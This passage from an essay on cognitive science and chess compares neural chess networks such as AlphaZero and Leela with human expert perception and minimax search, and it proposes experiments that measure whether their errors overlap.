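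Gobet and Chassy report that a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved less than 5%, but ten seconds leaves time for some calculation. It is also unclear how much recognition alone can achieve. CHUMP was weak, while Leela's policy output reached a rating of 2292 in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. Leela's network must either recognise much richer patterns than CHUMP did or do some look-ahead of its own.

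Hopfield's account of chess combines the two standards. He suggests that good players have acquired a "non-conscious chess co-processor", which quickly proposes a few reasonable moves. A slower, logical process imagines one of these moves, uses the co-processor to find reasonable replies, imagines one of those, and repeats. If the co-processor proposes four moves at each turn, a four-ply search has 256 lines, compared with about 1.5 million if there are 35 legal moves at each turn and all are searched. Hopfield thinks that higher areas of the brain may send an imagined position to lower areas, which process it as they would a real one.

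AlphaZero does this almost literally, since its tree search runs the same network at each new position. Hopfield published the idea eleven years before AlphaZero, but only as an illustration, and he didn't test it on players. The match is also imperfect because AlphaZero keeps an exact record of every position in its tree, while people have to go back over the same lines.

Hopfield's theory also explains why a player would switch from fast to slow thinking, which Dreyfus had found puzzling. The fast process is limited and sometimes wrong, but its wrong answers can show signs of error. The slower process can then change the question and try again. Leela's overridden solutions fit this idea in one respect, because running the network again on the position after each move usually reveals the mistake.

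### Which level a comparison addresses

Arguments about these standards often mix up three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr separated in his 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it follows, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

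Plain minimax and alpha-beta pruning show the difference between the computational and algorithmic levels. They solve the same problem and always give a position the same value, but alpha-beta pruning examines far fewer lines, so they differ at the algorithmic level. Running either one on a different chip changes only the implementation.

The term "minimax" can be confusing because it refers to both a problem and a procedure for solving it. The problem is to find the best move when each move is worth what remains after the opponent's best reply. One procedure for solving it is a program that applies this rule to every line. If AlphaZero and Stockfish choose the same move, they may be solving the same problem by different procedures. People may be solving a slightly different problem, since they want to beat a particular opponent before their time runs out.

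Move prediction, as in the Maia studies, compares what players and programs do but doesn't show how they do it. Probes, activation patching, recall tests and think-aloud protocols provide evidence about representations and processing steps. Brain scans record the implementation, from which researchers try to infer representations. Chunking theory is a claim about the algorithmic level, so physical differences between neurons and network layers don't count against comparing a network with expert perception.

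### Making the comparison fair

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) warns against judging other minds by an inflated picture of human thought, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. He first described it in animal research, where sceptics had compared chimpanzees tested by strangers behind a screen with children sitting on a carer's lap. In chess, the equivalent would be to compare a network's worst oversights with an imagined master who always calculates correctly. Chabris and Hearst found that grandmasters blunder about five times in every 1,000 moves, even in slow games.

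Buckner applies the same argument to learning. Critics point out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played more than 100 million games, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000. Buckner replies that people get many training examples from one experience, because they see it from different angles and replay it in memory. His reply is weaker for chess. In 50,000 games of 40 moves, a player sees about 4 million positions, while AlphaZero's 44 million training games would contain about 3.5 billion if they were the same length. Replaying a position in memory may reinforce it, but probably teaches less than seeing a new one.

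Firestone's main distinction is between competence (what a system knows or can do in principle) and performance (what it does in a particular test). For example, babies drop their toys without concern, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float, so they evidently know something about gravity. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each.

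In chess, it is easy to give people limits like a machine's. A network that chooses its move in a single pass can be compared fairly with a master who sees the board for a second and must then move. Adapting the task to the network also matters in probing studies. Firestone describes an experiment in which people could recognise objects in small pieces of a photograph, but their accuracy collapsed once the pieces shrank past a critical size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same pieces, which had been chosen to suit people. This looked like a basic difference, but when another team chose pieces to suit the networks, their accuracy also collapsed suddenly. Probing for concepts from Stockfish or a training manual carries a similar risk, because the network may use different concepts to represent the board.

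Fair testing can also confirm a difference between people and networks. In a task Firestone cites, people needed six examples to learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, while the best of several image networks was still near chance after a million.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, add two warnings that also apply to chess. A system may have an ability and still fail because it had too little computation or because one internal process interfered with another. And a procedure that differs from the human one may still be general and reliable. They accept human thought as a starting point for research, but do not require other systems to match it.

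In their examples, the same language model succeeds when it can take more steps. Turning on AlphaZero's tree search allows more computation, but it also adds a program that applies the rules, generates legal moves and records the results. The improvement therefore comes from the network and the search program together, and may be more than the network could achieve by itself with extra time.

### The three standards on the same tests

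The table shows the behaviour to expect under each standard. The entries are inferences from how each process works and from the experiments on players, since no published study has compared all three in this way.

| Test | Minimax search | Expert perception | Recognition guiding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines considered | All, except those that pruning can safely reject | None, or a few seen at a glance | A few moves at each turn |
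| More time | Every line goes deeper | Little benefit after the first seconds | A large benefit when the first idea is wrong |
| Unfamiliar positions | No loss if the evaluation function still works | A large loss | A large loss that search partly repairs |
| Typical errors | Missing what lies beyond the search depth | Playing a familiar move that fails here | Never examining the best move |

A single pass through a network does not follow lines of play in the ordinary sense, although Leela's network can represent parts of several at once. AlphaZero with search is selective, but it examines about 80,000 positions a second, roughly 200 times as many as Campitelli and Gobet's strongest players mentioned in up to half an hour. Its search is therefore "human-like" in how it picks lines, but not in how many it examines. The human figures come from what players said aloud. Buckner distrusts the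 reasons people give for their choices afterwards, but he accepts that thinking aloud can provide useful information about what they attend to.

The network without search differs from people more clearly in how it uses time. It does the same amount of work for an obvious recapture as for a mate in five, whereas players spend longer on positions where thinking helps. Search added almost 700 points to the rating of AlphaZero's policy output. Kasparov seemed to lose little strength in his fast games, but he still had some time to calculate. The comparison lacks a rating for a master playing from a glance alone. If that rating were also several hundred points below the master's normal one, the network's gain from search would look fairly similar to a person's gain from calculating.

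Minimax runs the same way on unfamiliar positions, so any loss must come from the evaluation function. Masters do worse on random boards and outside their own openings, though Holding and Reynolds's study suggests that they can recover some of the loss by calculating. The moderate drop in probe accuracy on Chess960 is in the direction that expert perception would suggest. But Lomasov and colleagues also state that the network they studied falls from a rating of 2750 to nearer amateur level when it plays Chess960. That could be a much larger loss than human players show outside their own openings, although "amateur" covers a wide range.

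Errors are probably the most informative test. Hopfield illustrates this with the digits of π. A program that prints 3.14159 could have used any of many methods, but one that prints 3.142857 has evidently divided 22 by 7. Similarly, a good move reveals little about how a player found it. A minimax program fails abruptly once a mate lies beyond its search depth. The newer Leela network's performance declines gradually as the mates get longer, which doesn't look like a search to a fixed depth. People's mistakes don't look like the result of fixed-depth search either, since McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that shallow versions of Stockfish predicted weak players' moves poorly. People's performance probably also declines gradually on longer mates, but confirming this would require testing them on the same puzzles.

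### When "alien" depends on the standard

Lomasov and colleagues reached their "alien" verdict without giving people a test equivalent to Chess960. They implicitly compare the network with a player who applies abstract principles equally well to any arrangement of pieces, which resembles the inflated picture that Buckner warns about. The drop is a defect if the standard is minimax, but some drop is normal in expert perception, and a network that showed none would be more unusual by that standard.

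Leela's parallel handling of candidate moves also looks much less unusual when compared with human pattern recognition, in which several patterns may suggest moves at once, than when compared with a person calculating one line at a time.

Conventional engines can seem just as strange to experts. In the last game of Vladimir Kramnik's 2006 match against the engine Deep Fritz, grandmasters thought some of the program's manoeuvres were primitive and naive. According to Gobet and Chassy, the moves had deep strategic consequences, and the program won. Ordinary search can produce moves that baffle experts, so such a move is weak evidence that a network has developed a new kind of thought.

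Other findings are odd by either standard. For example, Leela's network missed a mate in one because of an irrelevant pawn on g2. Minimax would find the mate with or without the pawn, and chunking theory gives no obvious reason for the pawn to make a master miss it. A tree search would correct the mistake as soon as it tried the capture, but that doesn't make the network's first choice more human. People might make the same mistake. Researchers could test this by briefly showing masters the position with and without the pawn. If the pawn made no difference to them, the network would differ from expert perception in this respect.

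### What would count against expert perception

The strongest reason to prefer minimax as the standard is that "expert perception" may be too loose to test. Any correct move can be explained as the network recognising a pattern, and any mistake as a pattern misleading it, so no result could count against the comparison. Researchers can avoid this by specifying beforehand which errors the network should share with people.

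Suppose that masters see a series of puzzles for one second each and have to move immediately. A network of about the same accuracy solves them in a single pass, and so does a minimax engine limited to that accuracy. If two players get shares a and b of the puzzles right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on this share of the puzzles:

chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

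The similarity of their mistakes is then

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both players solve 80% of the puzzles, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.64 + 0.04). If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same puzzles. Any two players' mistakes are likely to overlap somewhat because some puzzles are harder than others, so the engine is needed for comparison. If the network's mistakes matched the masters' no better than the engine's did, that would count against expert perception as the standard.

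Researchers could also test masters and the network on unfamiliar positions. They could take puzzles from ordinary games and rearrange the pieces that play no part in the solution, so that the winning line stays the same but the familiar formations disappear. If the masters' accuracy after a one-second look fell sharply and the network's hardly changed, the network would not be relying on familiarity as people do.

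The mixture of recognition and search needs its own test, because it can fit almost any result if its proportions are free to vary. The same masters could retry the puzzles they had missed, with ten minutes for each, while the network retried its own failures with tree search. On puzzles that both had missed, extra thinking and extra simulations should tend to correct the same mistakes. If they corrected largely different ones, a network with search would be a poor model of human calculation, even if its final score matched the masters'.
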